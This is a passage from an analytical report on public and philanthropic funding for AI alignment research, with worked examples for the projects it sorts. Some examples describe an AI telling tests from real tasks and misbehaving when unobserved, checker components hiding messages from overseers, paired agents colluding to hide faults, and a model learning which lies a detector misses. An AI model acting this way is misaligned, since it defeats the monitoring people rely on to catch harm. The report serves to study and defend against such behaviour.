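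Eleven projects are too few to show that AISI funded no agent theory. Even if six of the 60 were agent theory, 11 projects picked at random would miss all six more than a quarter of the time. The 11 are also not a random sample. AISI picked three of them to illustrate the range of the portfolio, and universities or funders publicised the rest. An independent researcher working on the foundations of agency would be less likely to have a press office to publicise the project.

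### What AISI chose to describe

A language model trained on the web is given facts, opinions, advertising and lies in much the same format, and it may pick up the habits of the people who wrote them. To avoid this in its Scientist AI, LawZero is building a "contextualization" system that records where a statement came from and how far to trust it. From a press release, for example, the model could learn that a company claims its drug works, without treating the claim as true.

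LawZero wants the component that checks hypotheses to have as little agency as possible, because a checker with its own goals might approve whatever served them. If the measure of agency is poor, training could produce a checker that scores well on it but still has goals of its own. The checker and the component that proposes hypotheses communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow, but they could still hide messages in their choice of words. AISI has posed this problem to cryptographers.

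Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues will study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time, and what designers can gain by controlling its memory. A developer can make an AI system forget what it learned last week. Economists who study people have no equivalent tool, because a company can't do this to an employee.

A small example shows why that might be useful. Suppose one task in five is secretly a test. Misbehaving on a real task is worth 1 to the system, and getting caught in a test is worth −10. A system that can't tell tests from real tasks loses an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 each time it misbehaves, so it behaves. If it remembers past tests well enough to recognise new ones, it can misbehave on every real task without getting caught. Making it forget restores the incentive to behave, but an assistant that forgets its tests may also forget what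 its user likes, so the designer has to decide what it should remember.

The example assumes that a system without memory of earlier tests can't recognise a new one. The three group leaders in Tübingen will study whether this is true of current models. They plan to measure how well models detect tests, build models that behave differently when they detect one, and look for ways to reduce this ability. The economists' theory would have little practical use if models could recognise a test from its wording alone.

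Silverstein and Ganguli want developers to be able to predict what training will produce. Training uses an optimiser, a procedure that adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. If each possible network is a place in a landscape, and the height of that place is the network's error, then an ordinary optimiser moves like a ball rolling with friction. It comes to rest in some valley, but nobody knows beforehand which one.

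Energy Conserving Descent, a method Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, removes the friction. The ball keeps moving, and if its path is chaotic enough to explore the whole landscape, physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in any region. Suppose the calculation gave a 90% chance of a network that gives the answers raters like, and a 10% chance of one that gives true answers. Developers would know the odds before training and could try to change them. The Stanford team will test the method on larger models, along with a change to the attention blocks, which let a language model relate words to each other. It will also check whether predictability helps steer training towards complicated, aligned solutions instead of simpler, misaligned ones.

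Steering requires knowing which regions of the landscape contain aligned networks. Energy Conserving Descent could supply the probabilities, but other researchers have to find a way to recognise the networks that developers want. A theory of goals might help with this.

### The awards closest to agent theory

Van Roy's "A Mathematical Model of Misalignment" will describe in general terms how a training process can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. For example, an AI system that runs a power grid might earn a reward whenever the control-room display shows no faults. If the display is always accurate during training, a system whose goal is a healthy grid earns the same reward as one whose goal is a fault-free display. They behave differently only when a sensor breaks, because the second system then has no incentive to report it.

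The training data can't determine which of the two goals the network will learn, so a model of misalignment has to include the factors that do. These might be the order of the training examples or how easily the network can represent each goal. The model also has to distinguish cases where the difference between the goals is catastrophic from cases where it is merely a nuisance. This is close to the question about hidden optimisers in AISI's agenda.

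The project counts as adjacent because its stated aim is to study the training process. It would count as agent theory if Van Roy set out to define what it means for a trained network to have one goal and not the other. He may well have to do so, because he can't model where a goal comes from without some way of representing it. If projects were classified by what they are likely to need instead of by their stated aims, this one would probably count as agent theory.

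Van Roy also works with Ramesh Johari and project lead John Duchi on "(Mis)aligned Preferences", about the data AI agents need to reflect what people honestly prefer. Developers often train models on people's choices of the better of two answers. Suppose 60% of these choices favour answer A over answer B. Everyone might slightly prefer A but answer inconsistently, or 60% of people might always want A while the other 40% always want B. In the first case the system should give everyone A, but in the second that would disappoint 40% of people.

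If each person makes only one choice, more data won't show whether people have firm preferences or choose at random. Asking everyone twice would. People with firm preferences always give the same answer both times, while people who choose independently with a 60% chance of picking A do so 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The number of comparisons therefore matters less here than who makes them and how often. AISI's agenda includes a harder version of this problem, in which the system can't observe what people care about. Agent theorists have worked on that version for years.

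Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto proposes to use game theory to find provable guarantees for several AI agents working together without supervision. Two agents that check each other's work could agree to overlook each other's faults. Suppose staying silent earns each agent 3 points per round, while reporting the other earns 10 points once and ends the arrangement. If the agents never know which round will be the last but expect three more on average, silence is worth 9 points and each does better by reporting. If they expect four, silence is worth 12 points and each does better by staying silent. An overseer could prevent collusion by changing the pairs often or by increasing the reward for reporting. A guarantee based on such a calculation fails if the overseer has misjudged the agents' preferences.

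### Statistics and the first results

Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta are working on problems that don't depend on what an agent is. Kong wants a statistical framework for correcting a deployed model's bad behaviour through further training, including when that behaviour resists correction. Even a finding that corrective training can't be trusted could be useful, because developers would then know they need a more fundamental safeguard.

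Jiang applies standard statistical tools for rare events, developed in other fields, to the agenda's problem of very rare failures. One well-known tool breaks a rare event into stages. Suppose 1% of prompts push a model over a first warning level, 1% of small changes to those prompts push it over a second, and 1% of further changes produce a harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer is then one in a million. Running 10,000 trials at each stage, or 30,000 in total, would produce about 100 events per stage, whereas random testing would need about 100 million trials to produce 100 harmful answers. For a language model, the difficulty is finding warning levels that lie on the way to the failure.

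Kahn's simulated particle physics data could help with general questions about learning. Researchers usually can't tell whether a network has learned the causes behind its data, because nobody knows exactly what produced the text on the web. In a simulation, the researcher sets the underlying quantities and can check whether the network has recovered them.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), one of the early papers to acknowledge the fund, is experimental. It examines attempts to instil good behaviour partway through a model's training, and it also received a grant from Coefficient Giving. The researchers used AI to help with ideas and to run experiments under their supervision, which may be one reason experimental results are arriving quickly. By September, theorists had had their awards for only about seven months, a short time in which to find, write up and check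 a theorem.

### No second round in 2026

In February, the UK AI Security Institute promised that applications for the next round would open in the summer, and its website still gave that timing in March. By mid-August, it was telling researchers, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The simplest explanation is that the first round used up the money, as AISI's later description of the £27 million implies. Staff time may also have been short, because AISI offers funded projects help from its own alignment researchers, and 60 projects are a lot to support. Both explanations are guesses, but if the first is right, AISI probably had to choose in February between funding more of the proposals it had already reviewed and saving money for later ones. OpenAI's grant went to the existing proposals by design.

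The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) refers researchers to its grants page for later schemes, but the page, *Grants*, describes two programmes that are both older than the Alignment Project. Systemic Safety Grants chose 20 projects on how AI affects infrastructure and society, and is closed to new applicants. The Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered up to £200,000 per project, mainly for security questions such as cyberattacks and misuse. It was also open to other topics in safe and secure AI, and £200,000 would pay for quite a lot of mathematical research. However, neither scheme was set up to replace a fund for alignment theory.

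The gap matters most for the people AISI most wanted to attract. An economist or complexity theorist who first heard of alignment in August 2025 had a few weeks to learn the subject and write a proposal. Those who took a year to prepare have found the fund closed. The first Canadian grants could also run out in early 2027, before their holders know whether further funding will be available.

Britain still spends on AI security in general. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* reports a government plan of October 2026 that includes £70 million for a centre on software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. Each sum is more than twice the Alignment Project's total funding. ARIA also moved towards cybersecurity, where officials can point to attacks that are already happening.

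### Company money

When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the fund, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the news to questions about digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on. A more specific worry for alignment research is that a fund that needs a company's money has a reason to pass over good projects that might show the company's favoured safety method can't work.

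OpenAI replies that its grant didn't create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only allowed AISI to fund more proposals that had already passed review. The dates are consistent with this. Applications closed in September 2025, AISI planned to decide by November, and OpenAI announced its grant in February. A donor who joins after proposals have been ranked can pay for more of them but can't easily change the ranking. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's account, though, because AISI's announcement of the awards included neither the ranking nor a list of the projects that the extra money paid for.

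The reply also covers only one donor and one round. Anthropic and Amazon were already backers when AISI was publishing its research agenda. There is no sign that they shaped the agenda, and several of its questions, such as whether a model could deliberately hold back during safety training, would be awkward for any developer. But AISI may want OpenAI to give again, and a promise about the last round doesn't remove that incentive. The British state is also coming to rely on these companies in other areas. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, more than seven times the Alignment Project's total.

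AISI's main safeguard is its review process, in which experts and a moderation board judge the full proposals. A separate advisory board guides the fund's direction and research focus. Most of its members are academics, although Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, an AI developer that isn't among the backers. Bengio also sits on the advisory board, and his organisation LawZero won one of the 60 grants. Nothing suggests he helped judge its proposal, but AISI didn't explain in its announcement how it handles conflicts of interest, which would be useful to know both for cases like this one and for the companies backing the fund.

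Company money is probably less of a problem for theory than for experiments. Anyone with the right training can check a proof, whoever paid for it, so a donor can influence which theorems people try to prove but not whether they are true. Experiments on the most capable models often need a developer's permission and a lot of computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers find such work difficult.

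OpenAI also makes an argument for theory that ARIA and AISI have emphasized less. It wants outsiders to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working, because companies have no particular advantage in such research and nobody knows which approach will last. This is a better argument for agent theory than the usual one about guarantees, since a sound definition of a goal would remain useful if developers changed how they train AI. But OpenAI let AISI choose the projects, so its preference for such work should not have affected the selection.

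## Schmidt Sciences and the science of AI safety

Schmidt Sciences backs the Alignment Project and also runs its own safety programmes. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded the organisation in 2024. It pays for telescopes, climate research and biology as well as AI.

In its *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024), Schmidt Sciences said nobody had a clear way to tell whether a large language model (LLM) is safe. It wanted principled methods for designing benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and wanted those methods to stay useful as the technology changed. In February 2025, it announced its first grants in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The grants went to 27 projects and averaged about $370,000 each.

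A month later the foundation opened a narrower call, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025). Inference-time compute is the extra computation a "reasoning" model uses to work through a problem before it answers. Grants were for up to $500,000 over 12 to 18 months. Schmidt Sciences lists 20 projects, so the round cost at most $10 million if the list is complete. One grant, for a study of whether LLMs reason their way to conclusions they already favour, was worth $300,000, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026).

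The 2026 call, for the programme now named Science of Trustworthy AI, was much more ambitious. It offered grants of up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the other, for one to three years, and Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in the larger projects. Applications closed on 17 May, and the foundation planned to decide in the summer. In October 2026 its home page featured new grants for climate research and the humanities, but no awards from this call.

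Schmidt Sciences also ran two smaller calls. The first was a pilot on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* lists grants of $300,000 to $1 million for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour. The second is a $10 million joint call with ARIA, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Cooperative AI Foundation on the risks of many AI agents interacting, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. Its grants go up to $1 million, and the funders expected to announce their decisions in autumn 2026.

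### What the 2026 agenda leaves to theorists

For the main 2026 call, the foundation published 38 groups of questions in *The Science of Trustworthy AI*. Perhaps ten of them could be answered mainly with a definition or a theorem. An economist could work on tests that stay valid when developers or models have a reason to cheat. A complexity theorist could work on which problems are hard to solve but easy to check, since the answer would show what a weak overseer can verify about a stronger system. Another group covers how to quantify or bound misalignment, which first requires defining it.

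Most of the other questions need experiments on current models, because nobody can prove from first principles how a model's autonomy grows with its size or whether long conversations make it more sycophantic.

The foundation also wants experiments on scalable oversight, where AISI has concentrated on theorems about debate. Schmidt Sciences notes that most work on oversight has been theoretical, and it thinks models are now capable enough for researchers to test when the proposed methods work and when they fail. An experimenter could take a debate protocol that AISI's theorists have proved sound for perfect players and test how it performs with imperfect ones.

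### When a test result carries over

One of the agenda's questions is what argument would justify relying on a test or detector outside the settings in which people tried it. Suppose a lie detector for AI models misses 1% of the lies in a test set. Let p be the distribution of lies in the tests and q the distribution in real use. If no lie is more than k times as common in use as it was in the tests, so that q(x) ≤ k × p(x) for every lie x, then

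miss rate in use ≤ k × miss rate in tests.

If k is 5, the detector misses at most 5% of lies in use. The bound fails if the model starts telling a kind of lie that had zero probability in the tests, because no finite k is then large enough. The bound also becomes useless if the model learns which lies the detector misses and tells only those. Such lies made up 1% of the lies in the tests, so k is 100 and the bound is 100%.

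Researchers can't determine k from the test results, so they have to argue for a value based on what they know about how people will use the model and how training shaped it. Theorists could look for weaker conditions that still give a useful bound. Experimenters could train models against a detector and measure how quickly k grows. Schmidt Sciences also wants to know what evidence would show that an argument for a particular value of k is wrong.

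### What it would take to measure a goal

The agenda defines a system's goal as "what it reliably steers toward across contexts", as shown by its behaviour under pressure or in new conditions. Under this definition, the system may represent the goal internally or just follow a collection of habits that together produce the same behaviour.

Measuring a goal in this sense is hard. Suppose a company uses ratings from users to train an assistant to be helpful, and wants to check that it hasn't learned to seek approval instead. In 980 of the company's 1,000 test questions, the most helpful answer is also the one the user would like best. An assistant that seeks only approval would score 98%, and only the other 20 questions help the company tell which goal it learned.

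Schmidt Sciences asks for tests with construct validity, which means that they measure the intended property and not something that usually comes with it. A test of helpfulness, for example, has to separate helpfulness from approval. The foundation also asks for predictive validity, which means that the score predicts what the assistant will do in a real hospital or school. The test also has to remain informative after developers start training their models to pass it.

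Under the agenda's test, it makes sense to describe a system as having a goal if doing so allows efficient predictions. One way to make this precise is to count bits. Suppose a system makes 20 choices, each between two options. A plain list of its choices takes 20 bits. Naming one of 16 candidate goals takes 4 bits, but the description must also identify any choices that don't fit the goal. Stating how many there are takes about 4.4 bits, and identifying them takes about 10.2 bits if there are three, or 12.2 if there are four. The total is about 18.5 bits with three exceptions, which is still shorter than the list, but about 20.6 with four, so the goal no longer helps.

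The answer depends on the list of candidate goals. There are about a million possible patterns of 20 binary choices, and a list with a goal for each pattern would include a perfect fit for any system. But naming a goal from that list takes 20 bits, the same as recording the choices directly. A theory of goals would have to explain which candidates belong on the list. This is a question of agent theory, and none of the five theoretical areas in AISI's agenda covers it.

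### The projects Schmidt Sciences chose

The programme page lists 47 projects by title, without summaries, so the sorting here relies on titles, as it did for ARIA.

| Class | First round | Inference-time round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent theory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjacent theory | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other theory | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Mainly practical | 23 | 19 | 42 |

Four of the projects classed as practical are arguably theoretical, including "Safety in RL-Enabled Goal-Directed Agents" and "Utility Engineering and Moral Scaffolding for Safer Reasoning Models". Even if all four were counted as theory, the theoretical share would be under a fifth. If the four theory projects in the first round received average grants, their grants totaled about $1.5 million.

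Schmidt Sciences and the other funders support some of the same people. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists Zhijing Jin, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping among the programme's researchers, and all three also have grants from the Alignment Project. Shi Feng has an award from Schmidt Sciences and $820,000 from Coefficient Giving for work on deceptive models, according to George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems*.

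The adjacent project is "Multi-Agent AI Safety via Dynamic Games". In a dynamic game, each move changes the situation the players face next. Engineers use these games to work out in which situations a system can stay safe whatever the other players do. Agent theorists use them too, but the mathematics usually takes the players' goals as given.

"A Conformal Safety Assurance Framework for Large Language Models" takes its name from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumptions about how a model works. For example, a filter might score each answer by how harmful it looks, and developers might have the scores of 999 answers they know are harmful. They could set the filter to block any answer that scores at least as high as the tenth lowest of these. A new harmful answer from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It gets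 through only if it ranks among the lowest ten, so its chance of getting through is at most 1%. This guarantee doesn't cover harmful answers from other sources.

"Fundamental Limitations of the Test Time Compute Paradigm" appears to be about what extra thinking can't achieve. One simple limit is that majority voting can make answers less accurate. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the most common answer in 101 attempts will be right only about 2% of the time.

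The other two theoretical projects are "Formal Verification of Software", a subject close to ARIA's new plan, and "Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses". A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the AI reads, such as an email that tells an assistant to forward the user's files. A formal definition has to separate the effects the user wants from those an attacker wants. Requiring that emails never affect what the assistant does would be too strict, because the assistant then couldn't summarise them.

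### Bengio's cautious guardrail

One of the practical awards, "LLM-Derived Guardrail for Frontier Models as a Step Towards a Cautious Scientist AI", has the best-developed theory behind it. Its title closely matches that of *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an essay by Yoshua Bengio, who was among the first grantees. A guardrail here is a separate AI system that blocks another system's dangerous actions. In the essay, Bengio worries about a guardrail that is confidently wrong about harm.

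Suppose an AI system that runs a chemistry laboratory wants to heat a mixture. The guardrail considers three hypotheses about the mixture and at first thinks them equally likely. After some experiments, it has these views:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Chance of an explosion if true |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 90% | 0.01% |
| Slightly unstable | 9% | 1% |
| Explosive | 1% | 50% |

The average risk is about 0.6%. If the laboratory accepts risks of up to 2%, a guardrail that uses the average will allow the experiment. But if the third hypothesis is true, the real risk is 50%.

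Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works, lists a paper that bounds the risk under the true but unknown hypothesis. The paper's guardrail uses the highest risk estimate from any hypothesis that is still plausible.

A simple version of the argument shows when a hypothesis is implausible enough to ignore. New data can lower the probability that the guardrail gives to the true hypothesis, but if that hypothesis produces the data, 1 divided by its probability never rises on average. This makes it a supermartingale, like the score for the overloaded power lines. In the laboratory example it starts at 3, so the chance that it ever reaches 300 is at most 3/300, or 1%. The guardrail can therefore ignore any hypothesis whose probability has fallen to 1/300 or less, with at most a 1% chance of ever ignoring the true one. The explosive hypothesis still has a probability of 1%, which is above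 1/300, so the guardrail stops the experiment.

This only works if the true hypothesis is on the list, an assumption that Kosoy's research is meant to avoid. Long lists also cause trouble. If a million hypotheses start out equally likely, the guardrail can't ignore one until its probability falls to one in a hundred million. Some far-fetched hypothesis will nearly always predict disaster, so the guardrail may block almost everything.

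Nobody can calculate exact probabilities for a realistic list, so a neural network has to approximate them. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio described a training objective whose lowest possible value belongs to the ideal Bayesian predictor. Real training may not reach that value. LawZero has since published a formal safety case for Scientist AI and claims that the same honesty that makes its predictions useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. This is a developer's claim about its own system, and how far it can be trusted depends on how close training comes to the ideal.

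It isn't clear which of these results, if any, the foundation funded. The foundation has supported Bengio's safety research, and Smith, a writer at BGR, names it among LawZero's backers. The award counts as practical because its title describes a guardrail made from an LLM. The theory behind it counts as adjacent because it concerns estimating harm and would apply to any system whose actions the guardrail checks.

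### Does theory need a test soon?

Schmidt Sciences compares AI development today to alchemy, because researchers add data and computing power and hope that good properties emerge. It wants a science that predicts how models will behave in untested conditions. Theoretical work suits this goal, because a theorem about all detectors still holds when a new model appears. The foundation's rules also restrict theory less than before. In 2025 it accepted theoretical analyses but excluded "broad alignment theory" unrelated to inference-time compute. Its list of excluded topics for the main 2026 call doesn't mention theory.

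The joint call on multiple agents may suit some agent theorists even better. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists "emergent agency" among the risks that inspired the call, and studying that risk requires a definition of when a group of systems counts as an agent. Applicants must also explain why companies are unlikely to solve their problem, which is easy for work on such a definition because companies can't sell it.

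Work without a near-term test is still at a disadvantage. In the main 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences judged proposals partly on whether they would plausibly reduce risks from the most capable AI systems. It warned applicants not to be vague about their methods or omit what people would learn if the project failed. A failed experiment usually rules something out, but a researcher who spends three years looking for a definition of agency and doesn't find one may learn only that her approach didn't work. The foundation's extra support, which includes computing power, engineers and free use of companies' models, also helps experimenters much more than theorists.

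There is a good case for these priorities. Tests with human debaters exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, which led to a better theorem about debate. Experiments have also corrected theories that explained neural networks' success on new data by limits on how much they can memorise. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues, whose paper the foundation cites, trained networks on images with random labels, and the networks memorised the labels. Measurement can also come before definition, as it did with temperature, which people measured with thermometers for well over a century before physicists had a satisfactory definition of it.

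A mercury thermometer and an alcohol one can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between, and taking more readings won't show which is right. Definitions matter in AI safety because two tests of a model's goals could disagree in the same way. NSF-funded researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025 to plan a science of safe AI, and their agenda included theory alongside methods and tools (*Science of Safe AI*, 2025).

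Asking for tests on current models can also be premature. The foundation itself says models have only recently become good enough for meaningful experiments on oversight. If every funder had insisted on realistic tests in 2018, when Irving and colleagues proposed debate, today's experimenters would have much less theory to test.

Defining goals by behaviour has a similar weakness, because if a system behaved well in every test, evaluators would have no evidence of its goal until it was too late. Theorists could ask in advance what kinds of training produce such systems, but they couldn't offer a realistic test of the answer. Schmidt Sciences can reasonably leave that work to other funders as long as those funders keep paying for it, but in 2026 AISI had no second round planned and ARIA had little room for new theorists.

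## Public programmes in the United States, Canada and elsewhere

If ARIA's programme and the Alignment Project are closed, an agent theorist could look to North America, where the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the American defence research agency DARPA and Canada's AI Safety Institute fund AI safety research. All three support some mathematical work, mostly to prove or predict how particular systems will behave. Australia's AI Safety Institute contributes through the Alignment Project.

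NSF and the Canadian programme describe each project in a few sentences, so sorting their projects involves less guesswork than sorting ARIA's from their titles. The Canadian figures include the four projects already counted under the Alignment Project.

| Programme | Agent theory | Adjacent theory | Other theory | Mainly practical | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Closed to new applicants |
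| Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program | 0 | 3 | 2 | 19 | Active |

### Safety for the whole system

NSF ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two funders that work closely together. Open Philanthropy's grant equalled a quarter of the money on offer. NSF managed the peer review and made all the decisions, while its partners could observe the process and read the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. The arrangement gave Open Philanthropy the use of a research council's reviewers, which it had lacked when it assessed MIRI's papers.

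NSF wanted "end-to-end" guarantees, covering a whole system and not just its learned parts. Suppose a self-driving car's camera network misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car has ten frames to detect her in time to brake. If the misses are unrelated, the chance of missing her in all ten frames is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But if the network never recognises the one pedestrian in a hundred who is carrying a large umbrella, the chance is 1%. The network is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone is very weak evidence of whether the car is safe.

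Applicants therefore had to state what safety meant for their system as a whole and which assumptions about the environment it depended on. They also had to provide a way to measure how well the system met that standard, and test it in simulations or prototypes. NSF would consider the programme a success if future developers could explain informally why a system was safe in unpredictable conditions and support the explanation with rigorous evidence.

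In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. Most of the projects concern machines that move or control something physical, such as self-driving cars, robots and power systems. The researchers' backgrounds help explain this. According to *Science of Safe AI*, the report of a 2025 workshop for the programme's grant holders, most of the researchers came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled physical systems. In those fields, the designer normally decides what a system should do, and researchers work on making sure it does so.

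NSF left room for agent theory by including "competently achieving unintended objectives" in its list of unsafe behaviours. This happens when training gives a system the wrong goal along with the skill to pursue it. However, none of the 11 project summaries describes plans to study how a system comes to have one objective rather than another.

The workshop's organisers tried to broaden the field by inviting specialists in machine learning theory and language models. Participants sorted definitions of safety into three kinds, based on the states a system can reach, its resistance to attackers, and its effects on its users. They also thought that a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. This idea comes close to agent theory, because a system that behaves well only while watched also does the right thing for the wrong reason. But the participants treated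 the problem as one of explaining a model's behaviour to people, and did not ask what it would mean for the model to have reasons.

The programme is closed to new applications, but some grants are still running. It had two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. One later grant, listed by CPS-VO, a website for researchers of computer-controlled physical systems, runs until September 2027. The largest grants could last four years, so some may continue into 2028. A project on false and harmful answers from language models, described in Siebel School's *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, isn't among the first 11 and probably belongs to the second round. Its leaders at the University of Illinois planned to ask NSF for further support, but would now have to apply through another programme.

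### Three awards for theory

Harvard's "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term" is the most clearly theoretical of the 11. According to NSF's summary, it will develop rigorous deployment methods with checks, fail-safes and theoretical assurances that a system won't stray from its intended behaviour.

A simple calculation shows what such an assurance might look like. Suppose a monitor catches each harmful answer with probability d, independently of the others, and the developer shuts the model down the first time this happens. The expected number of harmful answers before the shutdown, including the one that triggers it, is then at most

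1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … = 1/d.

If d is 1/4, the model gives at most four harmful answers on average, no matter how long people use it or how often it misbehaves. This could be very useful to a developer who doesn't know how often the model will misbehave. But like the bound for the lie detector, this one fails if the model learns what the monitor misses. It also helps little if a single harmful answer could be catastrophic.

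The University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University are working on the foundations of safety assessment for autonomous systems with several learned components. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes two complementary kinds of method, one that produces a yes-or-no result and one that produces a number.

Yes-or-no methods often have to be cautious. One standard technique, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values that each part of a network can produce. Suppose x is a sensor reading between 0 and 10. One part of a network computes x + 1, another passes on x, and the output is the first minus the second, which is always 1. But a verifier that tracks only ranges subtracts a number between 0 and 10 from a number between 1 and 11, and calculates that the output could be anything from −9 to 11.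 If outputs above 5 are dangerous, the verifier can't confirm that this safe network is safe.

A more precise verifier would track how the two parts are related, but the computation this requires grows quickly. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and 100 such units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. A quantitative method could instead estimate the probability of a dangerous output. This would be more useful here than a false alarm, but it would be a weaker guarantee because a small probability of disaster still leaves disaster possible.

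Both projects are classed as other theory. The one adjacent project, led from Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State, is about reinforcement learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to do well on average. Suppose a delivery robot always loses 30 points if it takes a corridor. If it takes the stairs, it loses 20 points 99% of the time and 500 points the other 1%, when it falls. It loses an average of 24.8 points on the stairs, less than in the corridor, so it takes the stairs. A distributional learner estimates the whole range of outcomes, not just the average, so it can obey a rule that it must fall on fewer than one in a thousand trips. An agent theorist could use the same mathematics to study how an agent should treat rare disasters, but the project's stated aim is to make this type of learning safe.

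This classification depends on the weight given to a few words in each project summary. The Michigan project has "Theories, Algorithms, and Experiments" in its title and could just as well count as practical. A University of Pennsylvania project, counted here as practical, could be considered theoretical because it is meant to provide mathematical as well as empirical guarantees for reinforcement learning.

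### From verified helicopters to predictable AI

DARPA had already used mathematical proof successfully in a military system. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, tested whether engineers could build vehicle software that was provably free of the flaws hackers most often exploit. The teams rebuilt much of the software of a small quadcopter and of an uncrewed Boeing helicopter, which used the verified seL4 operating system core. DARPA then had professional hackers attack the new software. Even when the hackers started with control of one part of the helicopter's computer, they couldn't reach the systems that flew it. ARIA has taken HACMS as a model for its turn to cybersecurity.

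The property that protected the helicopter was easy to state because engineers could specify exactly which programs were allowed to affect which parts of memory. But nobody can write down in advance the correct output for most of what a language model does. DARPA's current programme on guarantees for AI therefore starts with the question of whether mathematics can predict when a model will or won't be able to do something.

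In *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ), DARPA criticises testing AI with quizzes, as one would test a person, because there is no reason to expect an AI to give the same answers to reworded questions. It wants guarantees about how performance generalises to questions outside the test.

If a model correctly answers 990 out of 1,000 random sums of two three-digit numbers, ordinary statistics is enough to conclude that it almost certainly gets more than 97% of all 810,000 such sums right. But the test provides no guarantee for four-digit numbers, or for the same sums written as word problems. To predict how the model will do on those, a theorist needs to know something about the method it uses, or about which methods training tends to produce. DARPA wants such predictions at three levels: specific problems, classes of problem, and what it calls "natural" classes.

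DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, requires theory teams to derive mathematical results about generalisation, validate them empirically, and write software that demonstrates them. The teams must also meet the programme's metrics and milestones. Other contractors supply the tests. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* describes benchmarks that can change from one test to the next, including questions designed to be difficult and unlike what a model has seen before. This is a little like the hackers' role in HACMS, because a theory that only explains old results will probably fail on questions written to break it.

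About a year into the programme, its manager, Patrick Shafto, reviewed its progress in a 2026 conference talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*. He said the field still had essentially no way to guarantee, or even predict, how a model will perform once people start using it.

AIQ funds a different kind of theory, about capabilities. This theory could succeed completely without settling the problem of unintended objectives. For example, a robot might learn to deliver letters in buildings where the post room is always at the end of the corridor. A theorem might guarantee that it can find its way around any new building. But if training taught it to go to the end of the corridor rather than to the post room, it would reliably reach the wrong place whenever the post room was elsewhere. An agent theorist would also want a theorem about which of the two goals carries over to the new building.

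### AI Forge

NSF's next large safety effort is *AI Forge*, a DARPA programme that resulted from the White House's AI Action Plan. In the plan, the White House told DARPA to set up a programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (the ability to withstand deliberate attack). DARPA was to do this with NSF and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI.

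The new programme differs from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in purpose and scope. NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries in 2023, but it is now one of the three priorities. DARPA (2026) wants foundational research that meets national security needs without repeating what companies already do. It also wants to make the research less risky so that leading AI companies will invest in it themselves. This is an unusual answer to the problem of public goods, since the state would pay for the early work in the hope that companies would take over later. This approach is less likely to work for a definition of agency, which no company could expect to profit from, than for a better way to detect attacks.

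Much work on control is valuable because it avoids agent theory, since the safeguards are meant to work whatever the model's goals are. Interpretability has more to gain from agent theory, because researchers looking for a goal inside a network need some idea of what would count as finding one. AI Forge could fund that work under its present headings if a university proposed it and the reviewers thought it served national security.

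There are no projects to sort yet. NSF said a non-profit would run the programme's research forum, which was due to launch in summer 2026. In August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the forum's website, showed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists 15 challenges for universities to work on. It shows the first funding cycle as closed and gives no dates yet for the next.

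### Canada's programme

The Canadian government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars. It gave CIFAR, which also runs Canada's national AI strategy, $27 million of public money for a research programme. (All the sums in this part are in Canadian dollars.)

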